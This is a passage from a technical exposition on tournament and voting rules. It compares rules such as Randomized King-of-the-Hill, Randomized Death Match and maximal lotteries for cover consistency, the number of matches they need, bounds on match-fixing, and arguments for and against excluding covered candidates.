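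In elections, maximal lotteries often use the size of each majority as well as its direction, and covered candidates can then win. Suppose that, in the four-candidate version of the example, 1 beats 2 and 3 beats 4 by 99 votes each, and one vote decides every other comparison. The weighted lottery gives candidate 1 a 99/101 chance and candidates 3 and 4 a 1/101 chance each. Candidate 3 can therefore win even though candidate 2 covers it, while 2 has no chance because of its heavy loss to 1. The guarantee that covered candidates never win applies only to the version that ignores margins, which is the one a tournament rule uses.

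### Rules that can still crown a covered team

Several other rules are Condorcet consistent but not cover consistent. Pennock and colleagues classified eight rules from earlier work and found that only Randomized King-of-the-Hill is cover consistent. The four-team example rules out all the others except the random bracket, which requires an example with five teams.

Randomized Death Match picks two remaining teams at random, eliminates the loser of their match, and repeats until one team is left. With four teams there are six possible first matches. Two of them eliminate team 3, two eliminate team 4, one eliminates team 1 and one eliminates team 2. If team 1 goes out first, team 2 wins because it beats both other remaining teams. Team 1 wins for the same reason if team 4 goes out first. If team 2 or team 3 goes out first, the remaining three teams form a cycle and have equal chances. Team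 3 can win only if team 2 goes out first, so its chance is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Teams 1, 2 and 4 win with probabilities 1/2, 5/18 and 1/6, respectively.

Any team in the top cycle can win under this rule, however weak. A chain of teams, each of which beats the next, leads from such a team to every other team, and the random matches may eliminate the teams furthest along these chains first. All 97 covered teams in the 100-team example therefore have a chance of winning.

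The Iterative Condorcet Rule removes teams at random, without playing matches, until one remaining team beats all the others left. The possibilities after the first removal are the same as before, but each team now has a 1/4 chance of being removed first. This raises team 3's chance of winning to 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and teams 1 to 4 win with probabilities 5/12, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/6, respectively.

The Randomized Voting Caterpillar puts the teams in a random order. The first two play, the winner meets the third, and so on. With four teams, this produces the twelve lopsided brackets from the earlier calculation, all equally likely. Teams 1 to 4 win with probabilities 5/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/4. A uniform draw from the top cycle gives team 3 a higher probability, 1/4.

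PageRank, best known as Google's method of ranking web pages, follows an imaginary walker who moves from each team to a random team that beat it. A team's winning probability is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. The tournament version starts inside the top cycle, which the walker can never leave. In the example, half the moves from team 4 lead to team 3, so team 3 has some chance of winning. Pennock and colleagues calculate the winning probabilities for teams 1 to 4 as 4/13, 3/13, 2/13 and 4/13. In a variant where the walker may also stay put, team 3's probability is 3/23.

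Pennock and colleagues leave open whether PageRank is monotone, but a five-team example shows that it isn't. Let every team beat those with higher numbers, except that 5 beats 1. PageRank gives team 1 a 9/31 chance, or 29.0%. If 1 deliberately loses to 3, its chance rises to 30%. Before, the walker always had to go from 1 to 5 before returning. Now, half the time, it goes from 1 to 3, then to 2, the only team that beat 3, and then back to 1, the only team that beat 2.

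BlockBonusedWinStrength, a newer rule that Ding and colleagues designed to limit match-fixing, is less strict still. When no team is undefeated, it scores teams by their own wins and the wins of the teams they beat, with a bonus for beating a team with only one loss. It then turns the scores into probabilities and divides any leftover probability equally. In the four-team example, the probabilities are 63/143, 29/143, 13/143 and 38/143, and the covered team's is 13/143, or about 9%. If a fifth team joins and loses every match, it still wins the title with probability 1.8%, so the rule also fails top-cycle consistency.

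The table gives the odds when the four teams play alone. The third column shows whether these odds always stay the same when weaker teams join, as dominant sub-tournament consistency requires.

| Rule | Odds for teams 1, 2, 3, 4 | Unaffected by weaker teams | Cover consistent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, ties by lot | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Randomized King-of-the-Hill | 1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
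| Maximal lottery | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Randomized Death Match | 1/2, 5/18, 1/18, 1/6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | 5/12, 1/3, 1/12, 1/6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 5/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform draw from the top cycle | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| PageRank | 4/13, 3/13, 2/13, 4/13 | Yes | No | No |
| BlockBonusedWinStrength | 63/143, 29/143, 13/143, 38/143 | No | No | Yes |
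| Random bracket | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |

The entries for the Copeland rule follow from counting wins. Weaker teams don't affect the result, because they add the same number of wins to every team above them. A team that loses on purpose lowers its own total and raises a rival's. Weaker teams don't affect a maximal lottery either, because they lose to every team in it.

### How many matches each rule needs

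A bracket takes $n-1$ matches. Randomized Death Match and the Randomized Voting Caterpillar take the same number, since each of their matches also eliminates one team.

Randomized King-of-the-Hill needs at most twice as many on average. Suppose the organisers schedule matches only as the rule calls for them, and leave out step 1, which doesn't change the odds. With m teams left, the prince plays $m-1$ matches. A randomly chosen team loses half its matches on average, so the expected number of teams that survive the round is $(m-1)/2$. The expected number of matches therefore at least halves from each round to the next, and the expected total is at most

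$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right)=2(n-1).$$

For 128 teams that is at most 254 matches on average, compared with 127 for a bracket and 8,128 for a full round-robin. But if the teams can be ranked so that each beats every team below it, the rule could pick the weakest remaining team every time and play every match. The schedule is also very uneven, since the first prince plays 127 matches and many of its opponents play only one.

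For comparison, Dey cites a proof that finding out whether any team is undefeated takes $2n-\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor-2$ matches in the worst case, or 247 for 128 teams. A bracket followed by extra matches meets this bound. The bracket takes 127 matches, and its champion, having already beaten seven opponents, needs 120 more to show that it would beat every other team. Guaranteeing an uncovered champion therefore takes about as many matches, on average, as checking whether a bracket's champion is undefeated.

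The Iterative Condorcet Rule needs somewhat more matches, on the order of $n\log n$ on average. The organiser can draw the order of removal in advance and let each team play the others, starting with those due to stay longest, until it loses. The rule stops as soon as some team outlasts the opponent that beat it. Most teams soon lose, and only the few with very good records need many matches.

Maximal lotteries and the uniform draw from the top cycle need many more matches. Dey proved that finding the whole top cycle, Banks set, bipartisan set or set of uncovered teams takes on the order of $n^2$ matches in the worst case. PageRank and BlockBonusedWinStrength also use the teams' full records, apart from matches that can't affect the result. Randomized King-of-the-Hill needs fewer matches because it finds one member of the Banks set without identifying the others.

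*On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (2024) proves that a randomised procedure can always find an uncovered team among $n$ teams in an expected number of matches proportional to $n$. Without randomness, the best known procedure needs on the order of $n^{3/2}$ matches in the worst case, and no deterministic procedure can guarantee fewer than the order of $n^{4/3}$. Shen, Sheng and Wu proved both bounds in 2003, and nobody has improved either since, according to *A King for Almost Everyone* (Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande, 2026). A deterministic cover-consistent rule must therefore sometimes use far more matches than a bracket when there are many teams.

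Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues show that on the order of $n^{4/3}$ matches are enough for a slightly weaker guarantee. For any fixed fraction ε > 0, their deterministic method finds a team that can reach all but a fraction ε of the others in at most two wins. The teams it can't reach this way are exactly those that cover it, so at most a fraction ε of the field covers the winner. The method first plays about $n^{4/3}$ matches spread evenly over the field, uses the results to select on the order of $n^{2/3}$ teams, and then plays every match among them.

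## Bounds on match-fixing

Under a monotone rule, a team never improves its own chances by losing, but two teams may still benefit from fixing the match between them. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match of their group knowing that a narrow West German win would put both of them through at Algeria's expense. West Germany scored early, and the two teams then more or less stopped competing. Nobody formally investigated, but the last matches in each World Cup group have started at the same time ever since.

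Cover consistency does not make match-fixing more profitable by the oldest measure of profit, even though it narrows the set of possible champions. However, the known cover-consistent rules do badly on two newer measures.

### The joint gain of a pair

Suppose a group S of teams fixes matches among its own members and so changes the tournament from T to T′, with every other result unchanged. The group's joint gain is the rise in its total chance of winning the title:

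$$\sum_{i\in S}r_i(T')-\sum_{i\in S}r_i(T).$$

Two colluding teams can fix only the match between them. The model assumes that they care only about whether one of them wins the tournament, as two e-sports teams with the same sponsor might.

Altman and Kleinberg proved in 2010 that no Condorcet-consistent rule keeps the joint gain of every pair at zero. Some other rules do, such as picking one match at random and giving the title to its winner. No pair can profit under this rule, because fixing their own match only changes which of the two wins it. But an undefeated team wins the title with probability only 2/n. Schneider and colleagues instead required Condorcet consistency and looked for the smallest possible limit on the joint gain.

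No Condorcet-consistent rule can keep the joint gain from fixing a match below 1/3 in every tournament. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any two of these teams can make one of them undefeated by fixing their match. If C loses to A on purpose, for example, A has beaten everyone and must win the title. Each team belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' chances of winning add up to 2, and at least one pair starts with a chance of at most 2/3. That pair can raise its chance to 1, a gain of at least 1/3. The bound still holds if there are extra teams that lose to all three, since they can only lower the total chance of A, B and C.

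The random bracket attains this limit. Schneider and colleagues proved this by matching every draw in which a fix could help the colluding teams with two draws in which it can't. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* gives a later, round-by-round proof.

In the later proof, u and v are the pair. If they have the same results against every other remaining team, it makes no difference to the pair which of them wins their match. The match therefore matters only while some team w remains that beats one of them, say u, and loses to the other. Suppose there is just one such team. If w meets u, then u is out. If w meets v, then w is out and u and v are interchangeable. Either meeting makes the fix useless, and each is as likely as u meeting v in that round. So the fix becomes useless before u and v meet at least twice as often as they meet while it still matters.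 When there are several such teams, the calculation is longer but the ratio is still at least two to one. The pair can therefore use the fix at most a third of the time, and gains at most 1 when it does.

The limit applies only before the draw. Once the teams know the bracket, two of them can fix a match and raise the chance that one of them wins the tournament from zero to 100%, so Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing the draw as late as possible.

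The Copeland rule is cover consistent and much more vulnerable to match-fixing, though cover consistency is not the cause. Let an odd number $n$ of teams stand in a circle, each beating the next $(n-1)/2$. All of them have the same number of wins, and some pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most $2/n$ of winning the tournament. If the team that would win their match loses it on purpose, the other has the most wins outright, so the pair's combined chance rises by at least $1-2/n$.

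### The proof for Randomized King-of-the-Hill

Schvartzman and colleagues proved that Randomized King-of-the-Hill also limits every pair's gain from fixing their match to 1/3. Let u and v again be the pair, and let S consist of u, v and every team that beats at least one of them. A prince from outside S loses to both u and v, so it removes neither. The match between u and v therefore can't affect the outcome until the rule picks a prince from S. When it does, each member of S still in the field is equally likely to be that prince.

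If u and v are the only members of S left at that point, they both beat everyone else who remains. One of them then wins the title, whatever the result between them. Otherwise at least three members of S are left, and there are three cases:

- The prince is neither u nor v. It beats at least one of them, so one is out and their match never takes place.
- The prince is u. The pair would like v to win the match, because v then survives the round. If u wins, v is out, and so is u unless it has beaten everyone. In that exceptional case v would have won the title by beating u, so the pair loses nothing by preferring v.
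- The prince is v. By the same reasoning, the pair would like u to win.

The pair can fix its match in only one direction. If it fixes the match for v, the fix helps only when u is the prince, which happens with probability at most 1/3. The pair gains at most 1 in that case, so its joint gain is at most 1/3.

No Condorcet-consistent rule has a lower limit on what a pair can gain by fixing its match, so a rule can be cover-consistent without raising that limit. An organiser who replaces a random bracket with Randomized King-of-the-Hill prevents covered competitors from winning and keeps the same protection against match-fixing by pairs.

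### Uncertain results

So far the colluding teams know how every other match would end. Ding and Weinberg's paper on the probabilistic setting replaces this with a model in which the results are independent and no team wins any match with probability above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. With ε = 0 every match is a coin toss, and with ε = 1/2 the results can be certain. The smallest limit on a pair's joint gain that any Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee is then

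$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3}+\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{3}=\frac13\cdot 2\varepsilon\cdot\left(\frac12+\varepsilon\right).$$

The random bracket and Randomized Death Match both attain this bound for every ε. The factor 1/3 comes from the round-by-round argument. The factor 2ε is the most the pair can gain by sending one team forward instead of the other. The last factor is the largest probability that the fix changes the match result, since the match might have gone the way the pair wanted without it.

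The three-team cycle again shows that no rule can do better. Suppose each favourite in the cycle wins 75% of the time, so ε = 1/4, and the rule treats the teams alike. Any pair then has a 2/3 chance of including the winner. If C always loses to A, then A takes the title whenever it beats B, which happens with probability 0.75. The results form a cycle with probability 1/16, and in that case the pair wins 2/3 of the time. The pair's total chance is therefore about 79.2%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, which matches the formula. With 60% favourites the limit is 4 points, and with 90% favourites it is 24.

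Whether Randomized King-of-the-Hill attains the same limits is an open question. It never allows more than 1/3, because limits that hold when match results are certain also hold when they are uncertain. In a bracket, the winner of the match between u and v takes the same place in the draw and faces the same opponents, whether it is u or v. Randomized King-of-the-Hill is harder to analyze because u and v meet when one of them is prince, and the prince also plays everyone else, so the teams left in the field may depend on who won.

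### Larger groups

The circle of teams also gives a lower limit for groups of k. Take $2k-1$ teams, each of which beats the next $k-1$. A team and the $k-1$ teams that beat it form a group that can make it undefeated. There are $2k-1$ such groups and each team belongs to k of them, so on average a group starts with probability $k/(2k-1)$. Some group can therefore gain at least

$$1-\frac{k}{2k-1}=\frac{k-1}{2k-1}.$$

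The bound is 1/3 for pairs, 2/5 for trios and 3/7 for groups of four, and it approaches 1/2 as groups grow. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule attains it. They also asked the weaker question of whether any rule limits the gain from match-fixing to 1/2 for groups of every size.

Schvartzman and colleagues proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule limits the gain from match-fixing to 1/2 for groups of every size. Their proof starts from maximal lotteries, which do limit the gain to 1/2 when a group fixes matches to make one of its members undefeated. The inequality that defines a maximal lottery implies that a team and all the teams that beat it together have at least a 1/2 chance of winning the tournament. A group that can make a member undefeated must include every team that beat that member, so it already had at least that chance before the fix.

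Teams can gain more from other fixes. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats X, Y and Z, and those three all beat P. X also beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. A sixth team, W, beats only P and Z. The maximal lottery gives P and Q a 1/3 chance each of winning the title, X, Y and Z 1/9 each, and W none, so Q, X and W have a combined chance of 4/9. If Q loses to W on purpose, then Q beats X, X beats W and W beats Q, and every other team loses to at least two of these three. The lottery then always picks one of the three. Fixing one match has raised their combined chance by 5/9, the same gain as in the six-team example that Schvartzman and colleagues found by computer search.

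To extend this to all rules, Schvartzman and colleagues replace each of the six teams with a circle of 313 copies, for 1,878 teams in total. Suppose some rule limits the gain for groups of every size to 1/2. In each circle, 157 neighbouring copies and all copies of the teams that beat the original can together make one of the 157 undefeated, so this combined group must already have at least a 1/2 chance of winning. These conditions force each circle's total chance to be almost what the maximal lottery gives the original team. The copies of the trio can then gain nearly 5/9, which contradicts the limit of 1/2. Schvartzman and colleagues state the result for groups of up to 939, the number of copies of the trio. But the step that determines the totals also needs larger groups for any team with three or more losses, so the safer conclusion is that no rule for 1,878 teams limits the gain for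 groups of every size to 1/2.

Another rule limits any group's gain from match-fixing to 2/3. If nobody is undefeated, it draws the champion from the maximal lottery with probability 2/3 and from the whole field at random with probability 1/3. A group that can make one of its members undefeated already has at least half of the lottery's 2/3 share, or 1/3, so it can gain at most 2/3. Any other fix affects only the lottery's share, so it also gains at most 2/3. The maximal lottery is cover consistent on its own, but this rule is not, because the random draw gives every team some chance.

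Dinev and Weinberg proved a better bound for trios by showing that Randomized Death Match limits their gain from match-fixing to 31/60. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) reduced this to 1/2 with a monotone rule that also limits the gain for pairs to 1/3. When some team is close to being undefeated, the rule gives most of the winning probability to a few significant teams and divides the rest equally among the others, which can include covered teams.

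The best lower bound for trios is still 2/5. Mikšaník and colleagues show that a 25-team rule that limits trios to 2/5 and always picks the winner from the top cycle could be extended to every larger field with a limit of 0.496, which would narrow the gap. The extended rule would divide the teams into 25 groups, send a random member of each group's top cycle to a final, and apply the 25-team rule there.

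Neither the random bracket nor Randomized King-of-the-Hill protects much against collusion by large groups. Suppose that in a superman–kryptonite tournament with $k+1$ teams, everyone except the superman colludes to make the kryptonite undefeated. Under Randomized King-of-the-Hill, the superman would have won without collusion unless the first prince was the superman or the kryptonite, so the group's chance of winning rises by $(k-1)/(k+1)$. In a full bracket, the superman would have lost only by meeting the kryptonite in the first round, so the group's chance rises by $(k-1)/k$. With seven colluders out of eight teams, these gains are 75 and about 86 percentage points, and both approach 100 as the group grows.

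### Gain as a multiple of the original chance

A limit of 1/3 on how much a pair can add to its chance of winning still allows a pair with a chance of one in a thousand to multiply it more than 300 times. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes limiting the factor by which a pair can multiply its chance. No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a limit below 3/2, because in a three-team cycle some pair has at most a 2/3 chance and can raise it to 1 by fixing its match. The paper's rule has a limit of 3.5. It gives each team a score that grows roughly geometrically with its number of wins, so changing one result can't multiply a team's chance by much unless the team is one win away from being undefeated.

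The random bracket has no bound on this measure. In the earlier four-team example, where 2 covers 3, teams 3 and 4 can't win any bracket when only these four teams play. But if 3 loses to 4 on purpose, then 1, 2 and 4 form a cycle and all beat 3, which gives 4 a 1/3 chance of winning. Under the Copeland rule, 4's chance also rises from 0 to 1/3.

Ding and colleagues proved that Randomized Death Match attains the optimal factor of 3/2. They consider a team that throws a match it would have won, and use induction on the number of teams, based on which team is eliminated first. A team's chance of being eliminated first is proportional to its number of losses.

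If some third team goes out first, the same fix applies to a smaller field, where the induction hypothesis limits the factor to 3/2. If j goes out first, the fix has no further effect, and throwing the match makes this case less likely. In the remaining case, i goes out first and j may go on to win. The fix makes this case more likely by adding a loss to i's record. If i already had two or more losses, one more multiplies the pair's chance of winning this way by at most 3/2. If i had none, the pair was certain to win anyway.

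The remaining case is a team i with exactly one loss, to some team x. The extra loss doubles the part of the pair's chance that comes from i going out first, which exceeds the allowed factor of 3/2. However, if x goes out first, i is undefeated among the remaining teams, so the pair was already certain to win without the fix. This part of its chance can't grow, and the unused allowance is large enough to cover the excess. If x is undefeated, it never goes out, and the pair has no chance with or without the fix.

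Randomized Death Match can choose a covered team, such as team 3 in the four-team example. Randomized King-of-the-Hill is cover consistent, but it has no upper limit on the factor. A five-team example shows why. Let X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. Team V beats Z and U but loses to X and Y. Team U beats only X. Then Z covers U and Y covers V, so neither U nor V can win under any cover-consistent rule.

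Suppose V loses to U on purpose. U is no longer covered, because it beats X and V, X beats Y, and V beats Z. Under Randomized King-of-the-Hill, if V is the first prince, it removes only Z, leaving X, Y and U in a cycle. U therefore wins with probability 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15, which raises the pair's combined chance of winning from zero to 1/15. A cover-consistent rule could limit the factor by which the pair improves its chance only if it also gave U no chance in the second tournament, even though U is uncovered there.

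The maximal lottery does this. If two teams have no chance of winning, reversing their match doesn't affect any of the inequalities that define the lottery, so the probabilities stay the same. But its factor is worse than 3/2. In the earlier six-team example, where A lost to F on purpose, their combined chance of winning rose from 1/5 to 4/9, a factor of more than 2.

### Gain weighed against the thrower's loss

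In their 2024 paper, Pennock and colleagues describe a team's selfishness by a number λ. A team with selfishness λ sacrifices some of its own chance of winning only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the sacrifice. Under a monotone rule, its partner must therefore gain more than λ + 1 times what the team loses. A rule that deters every pair at a small λ is better than one that needs a large λ, because it also deters less selfish teams.

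No Condorcet-consistent rule can deter pairs with λ below 1. In the three-team cycle, each team can throw the match it won, which makes its opponent undefeated. Over these three separate fixes, the partners' gains add up to at least 2 and the throwers' losses to at most 1, so in at least one fix the partner gains at least twice what the thrower loses.

Randomized Death Match does poorly here, despite its optimal factor. In the 100-team superman–kryptonite tournament, the kryptonite wins with probability 1/4,950. If it throws its match to the superman, it gives up that chance but raises the superman's from 98% to 100%, a gain 99 times as large as the kryptonite's loss. With n teams the ratio is $n-1$, so the required λ grows with the number of teams.

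Randomized King-of-the-Hill fails for every λ, because a covered team has no chance of winning and so gives up nothing by throwing a match. Pennock and colleagues show this with five teams in which every team beats those with higher numbers, except that both 4 and 5 beat 1. Team 4 covers team 5, since 4 beats 5 and also beats 1, the only team that 5 beats. Team 1 wins if the first prince is 2 or 3, so its chance is 2/5. If 5 deliberately loses to 1, then 5 loses to everyone, and the other four form the familiar four-team example, in which team 1 has a 1/2 chance. The deal raises team 1's chance by 1/10 and leaves team 5's at zero, so no finite λ is enough to deter it.

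This can happen even with four teams. If team 3 loses to team 4 on purpose in the four-team example, team 4's chance of winning under Randomized King-of-the-Hill rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and again the covered team, 3, does not reduce its own chance. To deter pairs from fixing matches at any finite λ, a cover-consistent rule must ensure that no team gains when a covered team loses to it on purpose.

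The Copeland rule fails this test because team 3 can raise team 4's chance of winning from zero to 1/3 without lowering its own. The maximal lottery fails in the six-team example with P and Q, where Q can throw its match to W and raise W's chance from zero to 1/3 while its own chance stays at 1/3.

Pennock and colleagues found the first rule for which a single λ works for any number of teams. It scores teams by their own wins and the wins of the teams they beat, and λ = 11 is enough. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reduced this to λ = 2 with BlockBonusedWinStrength. Under this rule, a thrower's partner can gain at most three times what the thrower gives up, and some tournaments come arbitrarily close to that ratio. The rule can also choose team 3 as the winner.

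Ding and colleagues also proved that a rule that deters pairs at λ has a factor of at most 1 + λ, and that any rule with this bound on the factor has a joint gain of at most λ/(1 + λ). Neither implication works in reverse. For BlockBonusedWinStrength, the bounds are a factor of 3 and a joint gain of 2/3, both weaker than those Randomized Death Match achieves.

| Rule | Cover consistent | Largest joint gain of a pair | Largest factor | λ needed |
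|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, ties by lot | Yes | Close to 1 in large fields | No limit | None is enough |
| Randomized King-of-the-Hill | Yes | 1/3 | No limit | None is enough |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | At least 1/3 | At least 20/9 | None is enough |
| Random bracket | No | 1/3 | No limit | None is enough |
| Randomized Death Match | No | 1/3 | 3/2 | At least n − 2 |
| BlockBonusedWinStrength | No | At most 2/3 | At most 3 | 2 |

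No known cover-consistent rule matches Randomized Death Match on the factor or BlockBonusedWinStrength on λ for every number of teams. With four teams, though, a rule can be cover consistent and still deter pairs at λ = 1, the lowest possible value. Pennock and colleagues worked out all the four-team rules that are Condorcet consistent with λ = 1. One of them gives teams 1 to 4 in the four-team example chances of 4/9, 2/9, 0 and 1/3. When three teams beat one another in a cycle and all beat the fourth, it gives each of the three a 1/3 chance. It never selects a covered team as the winner. They also found by computer that Condorcet-consistent rules with λ = 1 exist for up to six teams, and they conjecture that one exists for every number of teams, but they did not require those rules to be cover consistent.

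## Arguments for and against requiring cover consistency

### Why a covered team should not win

Suppose a judge gives every opponent a weight of zero or more and scores each team by adding up the weights of the teams it beats. Team i covers team j exactly when no choice of weights gives j the higher score. If i covers j, then i beats everyone j beats, so its score is at least as high whatever the weights are. If i does not cover j, then j beats some team that i doesn't, and a judge who puts all the weight on that team will score j higher.

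Schvartzman and colleagues argue that if i covers j, any reasonable evaluation should rank i above j, so j should not be champion. Similar reasoning supports Miller's 1980 proposal to treat the uncovered alternatives as the possible solutions of a majority vote.

Cover consistency can exclude a team from winning, but it does not determine who should win instead. In the four-team example, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. The requirement excludes team 3 because team 2 covers it, but a judge can justify any of the other three by choosing suitable weights. If no team covers another, the requirement excludes nobody.

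A random rule could follow the same ranking less strictly, by never giving j a better chance than i. By Chen and Hwang's theorem, a balanced random bracket meets this weaker condition. The argument for giving j no chance is that transferring j's chance to i would make the champion at least as good by every judge's weights. Only a benefit other than the quality of the champion can justify leaving j with a chance. Resistance to match-fixing may be one, since a team that can't win the title loses nothing by throwing a match.

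### Unplayed matches in sport and elections

Organisers of a knockout can reply that covering depends on matches nobody played. In the draw that makes team 3 champion of an eight-team knockout, teams 2 and 3 never meet. Team 2 loses to team 1 in the first round, while team 3 wins all three of its matches. If a title rewards what teams did in the competition, team 2 has no result to support a complaint.

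Whether a bracket's champion is covered depends on matches that were never played, but the organisers chose a format that leaves those matches out. Randomized King-of-the-Hill guarantees an uncovered champion with, on average, fewer than twice as many matches as a bracket, so a short schedule can still rule out covered champions. The usual praise for Condorcet consistency also relies on unplayed matches, because the champion of an eight-team bracket meets only three of its seven rivals. Anyone who dismisses unplayed matches as hypothetical therefore can't use them to praise the bracket.

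Schvartzman and colleagues illustrate a drawback of knockouts with the 2010 World Cup. Spain lost its opening match to Switzerland, which went out in the group stage, and Spain went on to win the title. A knockout would have eliminated Spain after that first match. The example shows the value of a second chance, but it isn't a case of covering, because Spain lost to Switzerland and so did not cover it.

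The excuse about unplayed matches fails in an election with ranked ballots, because the ballots already contain every comparison and a computer can count them without another vote. In the earlier three-voter election, all three voters prefer candidate 2 to the winner, candidate 3, but the bracket doesn't use that comparison.

The excuse is somewhat better for a committee that votes on amendments by a show of hands, because members reveal their preferences only on the pairs put to a vote. But the committee could hold a few more votes before adopting the result, which is much easier than arranging extra football matches.

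### Upsets

A covering relation can depend on a single match. Teams 2 and 3 have the same results against everyone else, so whichever wins their match covers the other. If team 2's win was a fluke, cover consistency excludes the better team.

A statistical model that goes back to Condorcet shows how serious this is. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) describes it for voters. The model assumes that the candidates have a true order of merit and that each judgment about a pair favours the better candidate with the same probability p > 1/2, independently of all other judgments. In sport, each match can count as one judgment. Suppose also that every order of merit is equally likely before the matches.

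If i covers j, then i is truly better than j with probability at least p. To see this, take any order that places j above i, and swap the two. Since i beat j, the new order agrees with the result of their match and the old one does not. The only other results affected are those of i and j against teams ranked between them. For each such team k, the old order places j above k and k above i, while the new one places i above k and k above j. If j beat k, so did i, and if k beat i, it also beat j. So the new order agrees with at least as many of these results as the old one, and, counting the match between i and j, with at least one more result overall. Each extra agreement multiplies an order's likelihood by $p/(1-p)$, so the odds that i is better are at least p to 1 − p.

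A win without covering can be much weaker evidence. With p = 75%, a calculation over all 24 possible orders of the four teams gives team 2 a 75% chance of being better than team 3. Team 4 beat team 1 but has only a 39% chance of being the better of the two, because team 1 did better in the other matches. The chances of being the best of the four are 44% for team 1, 31% for team 2, 10% for team 3 and 15% for team 4.

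In this model, where every match is equally reliable, upsets are a reason to doubt that team 2 is better than team 3, but never a reason to prefer team 3 as champion. If some results are much less trustworthy than others, a covered team may be better than the team that covers it.

An organiser can also check how fragile a team's position is by counting how many results must change before the team drops out of the set of acceptable winners. Suksompong reports this measure, which comes from Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong. For the uncovered set with eight teams, the count is at most four. An undefeated team reaches four if each of its seven rivals beats three of the other rivals. Brill and colleagues proved that if one team covers another and both are in the set of acceptable winners, the covering team's count is at least as high. Their result applies when that set is the uncovered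 set, the top cycle, the Banks set or the set of teams with the most wins.

### Margins of victory

Covering also ignores the size of each win. Consider these eleven voters:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

The majority results are the same as in the four-team example, so candidate 2 covers candidate 3. But 2 beats 3 by only six votes to five, and 3 does better against the other two candidates. Candidate 3 loses to 1 by 6–5, while 2 loses to 1 by 8–3. Candidate 3 also beats 4 by 8–3, while 2 beats 4 by only 6–5.

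Three well-known voting rules that use margins all elect candidate 3:

- The Borda rule adds up a candidate's votes across all the comparisons. Candidates 1 to 4 get 17, 15, 18 and 16.
- The minimax rule chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Candidate 3 never loses by more than one vote, while each of the others loses once by five.
- The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that agrees with the most votes in the pairwise comparisons and elects the candidate at the top. Here the ranking is 3, 4, 1, 2, which agrees with 39 of the 66 votes.

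De Donder and colleagues show that each of these rules can elect a covered candidate. The rules also have a statistical justification in Condorcet's model. The Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. The candidate most likely to be best is the Borda winner if voters are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, and the minimax winner if they are almost always right. In this election, all three methods favour 3. So the claim that every reasonable evaluation prefers the covering candidate is false when margins are available. This seems to be the most serious objection to cover consistency in elections.

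Using margins can also produce results that are hard to defend. In a five-candidate example by De Donder and colleagues, the minimax rule elects a candidate who loses to all four others by one vote each, because every other candidate has at least one loss by three votes or more.

A version of covering that takes margins into account would be a compromise. Under De Donder and colleagues' definition, x covers y if x beats y and has at least as good a margin as y against every third candidate. Candidate 2 then doesn't cover 3, and Borda and Kemeny winners are never covered. But this version doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins. If a Condorcet winner a beats b, c and d by one vote each, while b, c and d beat one another in a cycle by five votes each, no candidate covers another, so all four remain acceptable.

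The no-show paradox, in which voters can get a better result by staying at home, gives another reason to use margins in elections. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) shows that, with three candidates, only refinements of minimax can avoid the paradox among Condorcet-consistent rules whose outcome stays the same when every ballot is duplicated. This suggests that a rule should use margins when it chooses among the candidates in a cycle. It doesn't count against cover consistency, which requires no more than Condorcet consistency when there are three candidates.

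The objection is weaker in sport, where scores reflect tactics as well as strength. A team that is three goals ahead, for example, may rest its best players. Counting margins would also reward teams for running up the score against weak opponents.

### When the uncovered set is too large

Scott and Fey describe "smaller is better" as a central principle in the search for new ways to select the best alternatives. The uncovered set often does badly by this standard, because in large tournaments decided by coin tosses it almost always includes everyone. But requiring cover consistency does no harm when it excludes nobody, and in less balanced tournaments it can exclude nearly the whole field. Brandt and colleagues contrast the coin-toss results with evidence that real elections often have a Condorcet winner, who is then the only uncovered candidate.

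More troublingly, some uncovered teams are still poor champions. Moulin (1986) gives an example with 13 teams, four strong and nine weak. One strong team, a, beats all nine weak teams but loses to the other strong teams, b, c and d. These three beat one another in a cycle, and each beats six of the weak teams. Team a has nine wins and b, c and d have eight each, so the Copeland rule picks a. Only the four strong teams are uncovered, so this result is cover consistent even though a loses to every other uncovered team.

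The uncovered set can also depend on teams that it excludes. Suppose a fifth team joins the four-team example and beats only team 2. Team 2 no longer covers team 3, because 3 beats 5 and 2 doesn't. Team 1 covers team 5, since it beats both 5 and 2. So teams 1, 2, 3 and 4 are uncovered, but if team 5 leaves, team 2 covers team 3 again. The uncovered set is therefore not idempotent, meaning that applying the criterion again to the teams that passed it can exclude more of them.

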